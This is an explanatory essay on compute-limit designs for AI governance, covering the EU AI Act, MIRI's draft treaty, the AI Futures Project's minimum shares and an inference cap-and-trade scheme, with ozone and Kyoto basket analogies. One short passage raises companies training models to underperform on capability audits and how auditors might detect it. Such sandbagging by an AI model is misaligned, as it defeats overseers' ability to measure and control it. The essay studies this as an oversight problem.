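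The speed limits in the table are pooled limits on capacity, since they apply whatever a cluster of chips is doing. By Aguirre's rough conversion, 1,000 H100s run at about 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, so Miotti's ceiling of 10¹⁹ corresponds to about 10,000 H100s and Aguirre's of 10²⁰ to about 100,000. A speed ceiling also slows training. At 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, a developer would need 10⁸ seconds, or more than three years, to reach the 10²⁷ FLOP at which both proposals ban training. The 2023 US executive order used a similar measure, requiring reports on data centres with a theoretical maximum speed of 10²⁰ FLOP/s and very fast internal networks, according to *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, an article from the law firm Fenwick.

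Aguirre's ceiling is narrower than the table suggests. It limits how fast one AI system produces outputs, so a company could run several systems at the limit. OpenAI could have run about seventeen with the 1.74 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI estimates it had at the end of 2025.

Aguirre's limit on total computing is in some ways a better example of pooling, because it adds training and inference together. In the essay's *Appendixes*, he defines the "Output Compute" of an AI output as all the computing that could have affected it. This covers preparing the data, training and fine-tuning the model, and running it. If the model used another model's output, the computing behind that output counts too, and so on back to the point where a person significantly changed the input.

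Suppose a developer uses 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP for pretraining and another 10²⁶ for fine-tuning, including preparing the data. A ceiling of 10²⁷ leaves 3 × 10²⁶ for producing any one output. An ordinary answer would use a tiny fraction of that. A system that worked continuously at the maximum permitted speed, with each step building on the last, would use it up in about 35 days. A developer who trained a smaller model could let it work for longer, trading training compute for inference compute within a single system.

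### Partial pooling in the EU AI Act

The European Union pools the computing used to train a model but leaves out the computing used to run it for customers. Under the AI Act, the EU presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses "systemic risk", and its developer must assess the model's dangers and report serious incidents. As a general rule, the European Commission asks developers to count all the computing that contributed to a model's capabilities, including pretraining, fine-tuning and the computing used to train any other models whose parameters they merged into it. Every operation counts equally, whatever its numerical precision, so switching to faster, less precise arithmetic doesn't let a developer do more operations before reaching the threshold.

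The computing used to generate synthetic data, which is training data made by a model, counts toward the total unless the data is publicly accessible. A developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 must count the computing for all 100, because it needed all of them to find those 10. Publicly accessible data is exempt because it may be indistinguishable from other public data. In principle, a developer could therefore generate a large dataset, publish it, and leave the computing out of the total.

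The Commission also leaves out safety testing, exploratory research whose only result is what the developer's staff learn, and the training of reward models, which score a model's answers during reinforcement learning. In distillation, where a small model learns to imitate a larger one, the developer doesn't have to count the larger model's training, though Aguirre would count it.

The European Commission counts a developer's later changes to a model in the same basket as the original training, but counts another company's changes separately. It considers a model's life to begin with its main pretraining run, and treats everything the developer does to it afterwards as work on the same model, even after release. If a developer trains a model with 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP and later uses 10²⁵ for reinforcement learning, the total rises to 7 × 10²⁵. Another company that modifies the model takes on a developer's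 duties only if it uses more than a third of the original training computing, here 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If it can't find out or estimate the original figure for a systemic-risk model, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ instead. The Commission's *General FAQ* describes the threshold for modifications as high and says most won't reach it.

An article by Epoch AI and contributors to a Google DeepMind policy newsletter argues that counting only pretraining and post-training misses growing parts of AI development. One is generating synthetic data, which for Microsoft's phi-4, an extreme case, took computing equal to about 25% of the pretraining budget. The EU counts this computing, but the US executive order did not. Another is distillation. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of a larger model's performance with about 3% of the computing used to train the larger model. Reward models and the software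 tools that models use after release also improve results without being counted in the usual total.

The best reply is that regulators can count more kinds of computing. Erben and colleagues recommend including computing by default and excluding it only under clear criteria. When it is unclear whether a technique should count, they would include its computing if it directly updates the final model's parameters or creates training inputs that depend on the model's current state. This would cover practice attempts in reinforcement learning and a larger model's labelling of examples during distillation. To reduce paperwork, Erben and colleagues would let developers leave out smaller items that together make up less than 20% of the total. Epoch AI's criticism of a narrow pool is partly an argument for a wider one, since Epoch AI also suggests that governments might regulate whole organisations,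 which would avoid many of these definitions.

A wider count doesn't answer Epoch AI's other criticism, that some computing improves models much more than other computing. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 48% on a set of difficult science questions. o1-high, a reasoning model that Epoch AI believes OpenAI built from GPT-4o, scored 77%. The extra training probably took less than 10% as much computing as GPT-4o's pretraining, though o1-high also used more computing to answer each question. Epoch AI expects that using the same computing for more pretraining would have made almost no difference. If regulators count the two kinds of training equally, a developer near the threshold can replace less useful operations with more useful ones without changing its total.

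The level of the threshold matters as well as its scope. The Commission announced that it would begin enforcing its rules for these models on August 2, 2026 (Xinhua, *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2*, 2026). In April, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that tens of models would probably pass the 2023 threshold within months and that the Commission had not committed to updating it. Erben and colleagues had recommended raising it to 10²⁶ FLOP so that regulators could focus on the most advanced models.

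### Risk-weighted permits

Pooling can also work between companies. In *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, a February 2026 article for the World Economic Forum, Christoph proposes permits modelled on the EU's carbon market. A regulator would decide which training runs are high-stakes, based on how much computing they use and on signs of capability, and cap the total computing for such runs over a given period. Developers would need permits for these runs and could trade the permits with each other. A developer who could postpone a run cheaply would sell permits to one who couldn't, so the group would meet the cap at the lowest cost.

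The number of permits a developer needed would also depend on a risk multiplier, informed by independent evaluations:

permits needed = computing used × risk multiplier

If two developers each planned a run of 100 units, the one with strong safeguards and a multiplier of 0.8 would need 80 permits, while the one with weak safeguards and a multiplier of 1.5 would need 150. The second developer would save money by improving its safeguards, which is the incentive the multiplier is meant to create.

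Christoph's multiplier has the same place in the sum as an ODP, but it rates a developer's safeguards and the risk of misuse, so the same training run would count differently depending on who carried it out. An ODP describes a chemical's physical effect on the ozone layer, so a tonne of CFC-12 counts the same whichever company makes it. Chemical companies could argue about an ODP but couldn't change the chemistry behind it. A developer can improve its rating by becoming safer, but also by getting better at passing evaluations, and it could relax its safeguards afterwards.

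The multiplier also means the cap doesn't fix the amount of computing. With 100 permits and a multiplier of 1 for everyone, developers could use 100 units. If they all improved their safeguards and their multipliers fell to 0.5, they could use 200. Total danger wouldn't rise if the safeguards really halved the danger of each unit, but it would if they improved test results without reducing the danger that much.

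Christoph would rely on random audits and escalating penalties to make compliance cheaper than evasion. If auditors caught one evader in ten and evasion saved $10 million, the penalty would have to exceed $100 million to make evasion unprofitable on average. Auditors would have to check safeguards as well as computing, since both affect the number of permits.

Christoph's scheme pools developers but not all their uses of computing. The cap would exclude customer service, small experiments and any training run that the regulator doesn't class as high-stakes. A company could not gain permits by serving fewer customers, but it could shift effort from one large run to many smaller ones. Christoph acknowledges that developers might split up their work this way, and that the regulator would find it hard to define a high-stakes run.

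### The cost to ordinary users

A pooled limit low enough to slow AI development might also take AI away from people who use it for ordinary things. Suppose a company again uses 50 units for research and 50 for customers, and a government wants to halve its research. A separate limit of 25 on research would do this and leave all 50 units for customers. Under a pooled limit of 50, the company might halve both uses, or it might drop its customers and keep all its research. To be certain that research fell to 25, the government would have to set the pooled limit at 25, a 75% cut that might leave nothing for customers.

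A company would rarely go that far, because customers help pay for the chips. But investors might fund it through a few years of low revenue if they expected its next model to be much better, and a government that relied on the company's fear of losing revenue would let the company decide how much to cut research. The government could instead set the pooled limit near the present total. This would slow growth without requiring any cut in the computing that customers already use, though the company could still move some of that computing to research.

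The best reply is to pool the computing behind each AI system instead of all of a company's computing. Under Aguirre's ceiling, a hundred million people could each ask a question without bringing the company closer to the limit, because the computing for one answer doesn't count towards another. Only a system that combined very large amounts of training and inference would reach 10²⁷ FLOP. Aguirre expects the rules to affect only a few large companies and fairly large clusters, and would let governments adjust the ceilings.

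This protects ordinary users but does not limit a company's total research. The company could run thousands of experiments below the ceiling and use what it learned to build better models with the same amount of computing. Aguirre calls a computing limit a "somewhat blunt tool" and thinks it is unlikely to prevent AI powerful enough to disrupt society unless the limit is quite low. Governments could lower the ceiling as methods improved, but it would eventually restrict the models people already use.

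## The case for separate limits

A government that mainly fears one use of computing can limit that use and leave the others alone. A separate limit on research caps how much research a company can do, however profitable research becomes. Separate limits give up some of the savings from pooling in return for that certainty.

### Different uses, different harms

Training and research can produce models with abilities that no earlier model had, whereas running existing models for customers (inference) spreads abilities that already exist. Answering a hundred million more questions about recipes doesn't make a model better at designing a weapon. Inference has its own dangers, since a criminal who wants ten thousand copies of a model writing fraudulent emails needs only inference. But a company can refuse many harmful requests, while a limit on total inference would cut harmless requests as much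 as harmful ones.

Negotiators could try to account for these differences with weights, such as counting each research operation as ten. But a company could still do one more research operation by giving up ten customer service operations. If research became much more dangerous past some point, such trades could take a company past that point, which a separate limit on research would prevent. Separate limits can also follow different schedules, as they did for halons and CFCs, so research could shrink while customer service grew.

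Serving existing models is useful and pays for the chips, so a government has good reason not to restrict it. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, includes this idea in its definition of "pacing" AI. Governments would specify which kinds of automated AI research pose severe risks and set a threshold for each. They would encourage a company that passed a threshold to move computing and staff into inference and new applications, or into safer research. The company would keep its chips and much of its income, which should make the rule easier to accept than an equal cut to all uses of computing.

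### Banning large training runs

The draft treaty that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published in November 2025 limits training but not the use of existing models. Scher and colleagues wrote it to stop anyone from building AI substantially smarter than people at all cognitive tasks, which they fear would lead to human extinction.

The draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and post-training runs above 10²³ FLOP. Before a permitted run above 10²² FLOP, developers must hand over their code, their data and an estimate of the computing required, and get written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site. These runs may use only methods on an official list. Runs below 10²² FLOP need no permission.

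Scher and colleagues cite the 1974 Threshold Test Ban Treaty as a precedent. In it, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to keep underground nuclear tests below 150 kilotons. Like the draft, that treaty limited the size of each event but not the number.

The draft doesn't cap inference with existing models, though inspectors would check that chips weren't secretly being used to train new ones. The treaty's technical body could also exempt safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other activities it considered safe. With supervision, an exempt project could exceed 10²⁴ FLOP. Any member of the treaty's executive council, initially the United States and China, could veto an exemption. A parallel version on the website If Anyone Builds It requires a two-thirds vote instead. With two members, the two rules would work almost the same way, but on a larger council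 the two-thirds rule would stop a single country from blocking an exemption.

### Why post-training has a lower ceiling

The ceiling on post-training is lower because of models that developers have already built. In their commentary on Article IV, Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025. Developers have published the parameters of many of these models, so governments can't realistically stop people from running them. Governments can still stop people from making large changes to the models, because that takes a lot of computing. The draft therefore treats any further training of a model that predates the treaty as post-training.

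If the draft treaty had only the 10²⁴ FLOP ceiling, a developer could legally add 10²⁴ FLOP of training to DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. The result would have used five times as much computing as a new model could. The lower ceiling limits the addition to 10²³ FLOP, or 2.5% of the original. It also keeps developers who can't pretrain larger models from putting all that computing into reinforcement learning instead. The limit is tight by recent standards. If post-training made up about 20% of R1's computing, as Erben and colleagues estimated, it took about 8 × 10²³ FLOP, eight times what the draft allows.

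The ceiling applies to each run separately, so the draft, read literally, lets a developer post-train the same model repeatedly. Inspectors could refuse runs above 10²² FLOP but would not review smaller ones, so a developer could do a hundred runs of 9 × 10²¹ FLOP, a total of 9 × 10²³, without review. Negotiators could close this gap by counting all the runs on one model together, as the EU does when a developer keeps training its own model.

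Small clusters are another weak point. The draft lets people keep up to 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored sites, which cost about $500,000 in 2025 and which very few individuals own. Scher and colleagues chose the number partly to fit the training ceilings. Using 8-bit arithmetic at half their rated speed, 16 H100s would take 7.3 days to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴, but only 73 days to reach the post-training ceiling of 10²³. The rule would make secret pretraining very slow but do much less to stop someone from secretly modifying a published model.

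### When a limit on training isn't enough

Leaving inference unlimited makes sense only if existing models are safe to run, as Scher and colleagues accept. If developers had already trained a model that could cause a catastrophe when run, or do much of the work of AI research, governments would have to control inference as well as training. Those controls would be more invasive, which is one reason Scher and colleagues want governments to act early. The case for limiting only training therefore gets weaker as models improve.

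Better algorithms also weaken a fixed ceiling. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the operations needed to reach a given level of ability fall threefold each year. After four years at that rate, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would achieve as much as one of about 8 × 10²⁵ does now. Scher and colleagues therefore also propose banning research that advances toward superintelligence. Because counting operations can't detect better algorithms, governments would enforce this ban through intelligence gathering, interviews with researchers and protection for whistleblowers.

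### Minimum shares for everything else

A government can also limit capabilities research, which makes models more capable, by setting minimums for other uses of computing. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026) tentatively proposes requiring each leading AI company to use at least 70% of its computing to serve outside customers and at least 25% for published safety research. That would leave at most 5% for capabilities research.

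If T is a company's total computing, and m₁ and m₂ are the two minimum shares, then the most it can use for capabilities research is:

R = (1 − m₁ − m₂) × T

A minimum share therefore caps what remains, but the cap grows with the total. If OpenAI had used 5% of its estimated 1.74 million H100-equivalents for capabilities research at the end of 2025, that would have been 87,000. Epoch AI estimates that the world's AI computing tripled in 2025. If OpenAI's total tripled every year, its 5% would be 261,000 after one year, 783,000 after two (nearly half of its original total) and 2.35 million after three. Larsen and Dean's 15% cap on research would grow in the same way.

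Under a pooled limit, a company can do more research by serving fewer customers. Under minimum shares, each extra unit of capabilities research requires 14 more units of customer service and 5 more of safety research. Companies that wanted to do more capabilities research would have to build more data centres and find more customers, so the plan would not help a government that wants to save electricity.

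A company could still use its work for customers to advance its research by training on the answers it produced. The AI Futures Project proposes that companies agree not to train on customer data or anything else they keep from serving customers. They would also agree not to buy AI-generated data, because a company could otherwise sell computing to a partner and buy back training data made with it. These promises would address much of the overlap between inference and training if auditors could check them.

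Much research improves both safety and capability, so the group relies on publication to discourage companies from misusing their safety share. A company that used it for capabilities research would pay for all the computing and then have to give its competitors the results. But if companies had to publish everything, they might avoid testing safety methods on their best models for fear of revealing how those models work, so the group would allow exceptions, such as for code that reveals a model's design. It would first set the minimum safety share at around 5%, low enough to do little harm if companies misused all of it, and raise it to about 25% once the rules were working.

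### How much the shares would slow progress

The AI Futures Project tested its 70% and 25% minimums in its own model of AI progress. It assumed that the rule would begin when AI could fully automate software engineering. Its staff's median forecasts for that milestone range from 2027 to 2030. It also assumed that companies would use the remaining 5% of their computing for capabilities research, and that discoveries from the safety share would help that research as much as another 5% would. In the model, capabilities research therefore continues with the equivalent of 10% of a company's computing.

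Most of the extra time comes while models are relatively less capable, but the group would rather slow progress later, when mistakes are more dangerous and more capable models could help with safety research. A different rule, under which companies could use only models at least nine months old for AI research, gives faster progress at lower capability levels and slower progress at higher ones. The group recommends choosing only one of the two rules. These results depend heavily on the group's assumptions about how quickly AI could improve itself, which nobody has been able to test.

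The group would also adjust the shares as models improved. Auditors would test companies' models, including unreleased ones, and combine the results into a measure such as the Epoch Capabilities Index. If capabilities rose too quickly, the government could raise the minimum shares. If a company's total computing tripled, the share left for capabilities research would have to fall from 5% to about 1.7% to keep that research at the same size. Measuring capability would also reveal progress from better algorithms, which counting chips would miss.

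Companies might train their models to do badly on these tests. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could probably catch this by fine-tuning the models on research tasks and seeing whether hidden ability appeared. Automated auditors could also search a company's research for signs that it had trained a model to underperform.

### What AI 2040: Plan A limits

The AI Futures Project's longer plan, *AI 2040: Plan A*, mostly doesn't divide computing by use. It is a detailed scenario that the group calls a recommendation, not a prediction. In it, the United States and China agree to monitor each other's data centres and delay superintelligence until 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported the plan's release on July 9.

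The plan begins with a strict separate limit on training. According to an outline titled *Executive summary*, the whole world temporarily stops training new models, probably by restricting chips to inference. Training later resumes under rules that require companies to publish their algorithms. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* describes the main restriction from then on as a ceiling on models' capabilities. The United States and China raise the ceiling together until the mid-2030s, then hold it at about the level of the best human experts.

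Plan A also limits the supply of chips. The review *Plan A by AI 2040* quotes the plan's cap on total robot and computing production, which may grow no more than fourfold a year. The plan allows the United States 80 million robots and 5 billion H100-equivalents in 2032. Companies trade permits under these caps, and the computing cap is a pooled limit. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising an interview about the plan, describe countries using compute cap-and-trade to hold growth, apparently economic growth, to one doubling a year.

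Five billion H100-equivalents is nearly 3,000 times what OpenAI had at the end of 2025. A pooled cap that high could restrain economic growth but would not prevent a dangerous training run. To prevent one, Plan A relies on its capability ceiling and on monitoring what the chips do. According to a comment in the discussion *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*, inspectors would also monitor inference, because someone could otherwise use a permitted model for secret AI research.

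Consumer devices start outside the limits, but Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* explains that governments might act if production were on course to reach about twice current levels. They could then cap ordinary consumer chips, redesign them so that they can't train AI, or cap the ordinary ones while leaving redesigned ones unlimited. The last option would separate chips by what they can do, which is easier to check than how they are used.

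One commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement preferred to restrict the supply of computing much more heavily and let work on algorithms continue. They thought this might delay superintelligence by 15 to 30 years in many scenarios. This approach would be closer to a true pooled limit, but ordinary users would compete with researchers for scarce chips.

### Limiting only inference

People who worry about electricity may want to limit inference, which MIRI would leave alone. Bornstein and Bedi (2026), in *AI Cap-and-Trade*, propose tradable allowances for inference but no limit on training. They want to reduce emissions and help smaller companies and academics compete with the largest AI companies.

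They estimate that OpenAI answers 2.5 billion prompts a day. At 0.34 watt-hours each, the prompts use about 850,000 kilowatt-hours a day and cause roughly 350 tons of carbon dioxide emissions. They leave out training because they fear that capping it would be unrealistic and harm advanced research. They also cite evidence that inference causes an outsized share of AI's emissions.

A government would give each large company free allowances according to a formula borrowed from carbon markets:

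A = O × B × C

O is the company's output, measured in FLOP. B is a benchmark for how much power an operation should need, and C is an adjustment that could, for example, reward clean energy. If E is the power the company actually needs per operation, its allowances cover A/E operations.

Suppose a company's output is 100 units and the benchmark and adjustment are both 1, so it receives 100 allowances. If it needs only 0.8 allowances per unit, it uses 80 and can sell the other 20. A company with the same output that needs 1.25 allowances per unit must buy 25 more. Both have a reason to become more efficient. But because allowances depend on output, a company that improves as fast as the benchmark tightens can keep doing as many operations as before. The formula therefore puts more pressure on the energy used per operation than on the number of operations.

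Bornstein and Bedi nevertheless prove that companies would use less computing in a simple model. A company gains from a lower error, which falls as it uses more operations, x, but it pays a for each operation:

value = −x⁻ᵏ − ax

The constant k sets how the error changes with computing. The company's best amount of computing is x = (k/a)^(1/(k+1)). If it can sell unused allowances at a price of b per operation, the best amount falls to (k/(a + b))^(1/(k+1)), because each operation then costs the company b in lost allowance sales as well as a in running expenses. With k = 1, a = 1 and b = 3, the best amount falls from 1 to 0.5.

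The proof shows that companies use less of something when it costs more, but it doesn't show how much inference would fall in practice. The model assumes a fixed price for allowances, whereas a real price would depend on how many the government issued. It also measures the benefit of computing by the reduction in error, not by the number of customers served, so it fits a company that is gaining users less well than one that is improving its answers.

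The scheme could also speed up the research that MIRI wants to stop. A company short of allowances could move chips from customer service to training, where it wouldn't need any. Bornstein and Bedi could accept that result if total emissions fell, but someone worried about superintelligence could not. Each proposal draws its baskets around the harm that most concerns its authors:

| Proposal | Main concern | What it limits | What it leaves open |
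|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | Superintelligence | The size of training and post-training runs | Inference with existing models |
| AI Futures Project's minimum shares | Fast AI research before safety catches up | The share of computing used for capabilities research | Total computing |
| AI 2040: Plan A | Superintelligence before the world is ready | Model capability, and total chips and robots | After the first pause, the split between training and inference |
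| Bornstein and Bedi | Energy use and barriers to smaller companies | Power used for inference | Training |

Some of these rules would work against each other. The minimum-share plan would require companies to use 70% of their computing for customers, while Bornstein and Bedi's proposal would make serving those customers more expensive. A government that wanted both to slow research and to save electricity would need a separate limit for each goal.

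### Choosing the shares in advance

Under separate limits, negotiators must decide how much of each activity the world should have, and they are likely to get it wrong. Scher and colleagues describe many of the numbers in their draft as guesses. Nobody knows whether safety research can make good use of 25% of a company's computing or needs more. The ozone negotiators faced a simpler version of this problem when they set the HCFC cap, which included a fixed allowance for replacing CFCs.

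Setting the shares wrong can leave chips idle. Suppose a company has 100 units of computing, but its customers want only 60. If customer service must make up 70% of the computing it uses, the company can run only about 86 units: 60 for customers, 21 for safety research and 4 for capabilities research. The other 14 would sit idle unless the company cut its prices or gave computing away. A research start-up with no product would have an even harder time, since it would have to find customers before it could train anything. Under a pooled limit, both companies could use their computing in the ways most useful to them.

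Supporters of separate limits can answer that what is useful to a company may be dangerous to everyone else. Under a pooled limit, companies decide how to divide computing between research and customers, but other people would suffer most of the harm if research went badly. Negotiators may also not need to get the division exactly right. Scher and colleagues chose low thresholds because they think setting them too high would do far more damage than setting them too low. That argument is convincing if too much research could cause a catastrophe. It is much weaker for people who think catastrophe unlikely, because delay also does harm, for example by postponing treatments for disease.

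Governments can also change the limits as they learn more. Under MIRI's draft, the head of the technical body can change a threshold immediately if waiting would create a security risk, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the executive council approves it. The AI Futures Project would adjust its shares as it measured capability. But companies could lobby over every adjustment, and the AI Futures Project itself values fixed shares partly because a government can't easily use them to punish a company it dislikes.

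Countries may find it even harder to agree on new limits than to notice that the old ones are wrong. The critique *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that Plan A explains in detail how governments would monitor everyone's computing, but has no procedure for deciding what to allow. The review *Plan A by AI 2040* finds a similar problem with the cap on robots, because a limit per person would reduce China's lead, while the United States would object to a limit based on how many robots each country already had. Under MIRI's draft, the United States and China would both have to approve any lasting change, so a badly chosen limit could remain in place as long as it favoured one of them.

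## Does an equal weighted total mean equal harm?

Supporters of pooled and separate limits disagree partly about the factual question of whether equal weighted totals cause equal harm. A pooled limit controls harm as well as separate limits would, and more cheaply, if harm depends only on the weighted total. But if the same total can do different amounts of harm depending on its make-up or timing, a government that fixes only the total lets whoever chooses the mix and timing determine part of the harm.

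For two activities in one basket, pooling loses nothing if

harm = f(w₁q₁ + w₂q₂)

where f can be any function. Harm may rise slowly at first and then steeply, but an exchange that keeps the sum the same also keeps the harm the same. Now suppose that two chemicals both have a weight of 1, and that each is harmless until companies release more than 60 tonnes of it. Releasing 50 tonnes of each does no harm, but releasing 100 tonnes of one does, although the total is 100 both times. No choice of weights can fix this.

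### Two chemicals with the same ODP-weighted mass

Timing can cause the same problem even when the weights are accurate. ODPs compare ozone losses "at a steady state", according to *Fate of Chloromethanes in the Atmospheric Environment*, meaning that emissions have continued at a constant rate long enough for the ozone loss to level off. They therefore reflect each chemical's full effect but not how soon it occurs.

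Take a short-lived chemical that stays in the atmosphere for an average of 5 years and a long-lived one that stays for 100. Someone releases 100 ODP-tonnes of each. Added up over all future years, both cause the same ozone loss, which we can call 100 units. If a chemical's average lifetime is τ years, the loss it has caused after t years is

100 × (1 − e^(−t/τ))

After 10 years, the short-lived chemical has caused 86 units of loss and the long-lived one about 10. After 50 years, the short-lived chemical has done nearly all its damage, while the long-lived one has caused 39 units. The long-lived chemical takes 200 years to cause the 86 units of loss that the short-lived one caused in 10.

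A pooled limit would allow a producer to give up 100 ODP-tonnes of the long-lived chemical to make 100 more of the short-lived one, or to do the opposite. The first exchange would make ozone loss from that production over the next decade about nine times as great. The second would leave most of the damage to later generations.

Lifetimes do differ this much among real chemicals. CFCs last for many decades to centuries, according to *Quantifying contributions of chlorofluorocarbon banks to emissions and impacts*, whereas some chlorinated solvents break down quickly in the lower atmosphere. The timing of harm also depends on how people use a chemical. CFC-12 from a spray can reaches the air almost at once, but the same gas in a refrigerator may stay there for decades, so even a limit on a single chemical's production doesn't fully determine when the harm occurs.

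### What a single ozone basket would have risked

*Limitations of single-basket trading* (Daniel, Solomon and colleagues, 2012) examined what might have happened if the ozone treaty had put all its chemicals under one limit. Most of the researchers were atmospheric and climate scientists, and one worked for the chemical company DuPont. They found that a single basket could have put the treaty's short-term success at risk, because the relationship between controls and environmental effects would have been "non-unique". Even if every country had met its limit, ozone loss could have been higher or lower depending on which chemicals producers kept making. For example, producers could have kept making halons by cutting CFCs faster.

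Daniel and colleagues then used climate policy to study how the speed of a phase-out affects the uncertainty. Fast phase-outs left less doubt than slow ones about the effects of a given total. The two chemicals above help to explain why. Suppose a pooled limit starts at 100 ODP-tonnes a year and falls steadily to zero, and producers use all of it for one chemical or the other:

| Length of phase-out | Total production allowed | Loss by year 50, all short-lived | Loss by year 50, all long-lived | Difference |
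|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 500 ODP-tonnes | 500 units | 186 units | 314 units |
| 40 years | 2,000 ODP-tonnes | 1,992 units | 608 units | 1,384 units |

The slower phase-out makes the difference more than four times as large, mainly because it gives producers four times as much to exchange.

The climate comparison by Daniel and colleagues ignored technological and economic constraints, which would narrow the range in practice. A company can't clean circuit boards with a fire-extinguisher gas, and the worst mix allowed under a limit may be too expensive for anyone to use. The comparison is therefore better evidence of how much the climate effect could vary under a single limit than of what producers would do.

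### Kyoto's single basket

Climate negotiators chose the design that the ozone negotiators had rejected. Under the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, industrialised countries accepted limits on a combined total of carbon dioxide, methane, nitrous oxide and three kinds of industrial gas, including HFCs. The protocol weighted each gas by its global warming potential, which is the warming effect of a tonne of the gas over 100 years relative to that of a tonne of carbon dioxide. Methane's weight was 21, so a country that cut its methane emissions by 1 million tonnes could emit 21 million more tonnes of carbon dioxide.

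In *The Comprehensive Approach to Global Climate Policy* (1992), the legal scholars Stewart and Wiener had argued for covering the gases together. They also wanted countries to trade credits for reducing emissions, which they expected to lower costs further and bring capital and technology to developing countries. Their later article in Issues in Science and Technology, *Practical Climate Change Policy*, credited Kyoto with adopting both ideas but complained that it still restricted their use.

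The savings could be large. In *Multi-gas assessment of the Kyoto Protocol*, Reilly, Prinn and colleagues (1999) modelled two ways for industrialised countries to make the same weighted cut in 2010. In the first, countries cut only carbon dioxide from fossil fuels. In the second, they made the cheapest cuts in any of the gases and could also plant trees to absorb carbon. In the United States, the last tonne cut cost $229 in the first case and $150 in the second, in 1985 dollars per tonne of carbon equivalent.

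For all the industrialised countries, the carbon-dioxide-only plan cost nearly $62 billion a year more than the flexible plan, an increase of over 60%. Reilly and colleagues also describe this as a 60% reduction in cost, but if the flexible plan costs 100 and the other costs just over 160, the reduction is about 38%. Other estimates of the saving, for long-term climate goals, range from about 8% to 40%.

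Part of the saving came from planting trees, and the model assumed that governments would find the cheapest cuts. Reilly and colleagues acknowledge that measuring emissions from many different sources could add to the cost. In Eastern Europe, though, counting all the gases raised the cost of compliance, because emissions of the other gases were growing quickly and there was little room to plant trees. An AI company whose customer service was growing fast could likewise find a pooled limit harder to meet than a limit on research alone.

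### Equal totals with different climates

Reilly and colleagues also compared the two plans' effects on the climate through 2100. The effects were similar if countries only extended Kyoto's modest limits. With much deeper cuts that included developing countries, the multi-gas plan reduced climate change considerably more than the carbon-dioxide-only plan, although their weighted totals were the same.

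This doesn't necessarily conflict with the finding that fast phase-outs leave less uncertainty, because countries in the deeper plan still emitted a lot of greenhouse gas in 2100. The mix of gases countries cut probably matters most when they make large cuts but keep emitting for decades. It can't matter much when cuts are small, and after a complete phase-out there are no emissions left to exchange.

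Methane breaks down much sooner than carbon dioxide, so its weight depends heavily on the period chosen. Reilly and colleagues give it a weight of 21 over 100 years and 56 over 20 years. Two governments could agree on all the physics and still want different weights if one is worried about the next two decades and the other about the next century.

Fuglestvedt, Berntsen and colleagues (2000), in *Climate implications of GWP-based reductions in greenhouse gas emissions*, tested the 100-year weights with a simple climate model. One scenario cut only carbon dioxide and the other cut short-lived gases, mainly methane. Their weighted emissions were equal, but their effects on the climate differed. The IPCC, the UN's climate science panel, made the same point in its *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007). It added that if short-lived gases make up much of an early cut, countries get less cooling towards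 the end of the 100-year period than if they had cut only carbon dioxide.

Reilly and colleagues reached a seemingly opposite result because they assumed that countries would keep cutting methane until 2100. The benefit of a single year's cut fades because the methane would have broken down anyway, but cuts repeated every year keep methane levels low. A weight calculated for one year's emissions can therefore be misleading for a policy that lasts decades.

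### Separate baskets for methane and carbon dioxide

Some climate scientists want separate limits for short-lived and long-lived gases. In *Beyond the single-basket mindset* (2024), Miller, Daniel and three others tested how well emissions totals predict warming when gases are grouped into one basket or two. They built statistical models to sort many possible paths for future emissions by whether they would exceed a chosen temperature in 2050. The usual single-basket model multiplied methane by 27.9, a more recent 100-year weight, and added it to carbon dioxide. The two-basket models used a separate total for each gas.

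In artificial scenarios where the gases rose and fell independently, the best two-basket model made up to five times fewer errors than the single-basket model. Both models missed some paths that went over the temperature limit, but the largest overshoot missed was about seven times as large with a single basket. In the scenarios the IPCC collected for its latest major assessment, two baskets had almost no advantage. The largest overshoot missed was only 1.0 to 1.1 times as large with a single basket.

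Miller traces much of this difference to how closely emissions of the two gases were correlated. In the IPCC's scenarios, countries usually cut both at about the same time, so the average correlation was 0.83. In the artificial scenarios it was 0.06. The two-basket model lost its advantage when the researchers kept only artificial scenarios with a high correlation, and its advantage grew to a factor of 12.6 when they kept only those with a low correlation. Other pollutants in the IPCC's scenarios also made the comparison less clear.

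A single basket may therefore be good enough if everything in it rises and falls together. But Miller warns that countries have made few binding promises to cut methane, so nobody can assume the two gases will fall together. A pooled limit makes this even less safe to assume, because it lets countries keep emitting one gas by cutting the other.

A separate methane limit could be a budget. For an illustrative goal of staying below 1.7°C in 2050, Miller calculates that the world could emit about 6,022 million tonnes of methane from 2024 to 2050. In the IPCC paths that the model correctly classified as meeting the goal, annual methane emissions typically fell by 32% between 2020 and 2030. Members of the Global Methane Pledge aim for a similar cut of at least 30% over the same decade.

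Other researchers have tried to improve the single basket's weights instead. One method, GWP*, gives most of its weight to changes in a country's methane emissions over the previous 20 years. It tracks temperature better than the usual method in some respects, but Miller points out that it penalises countries that began emitting recently and favours those that have emitted for a long time. The choice of weights can determine which countries have to make cuts, even when everyone accepts the science behind it.

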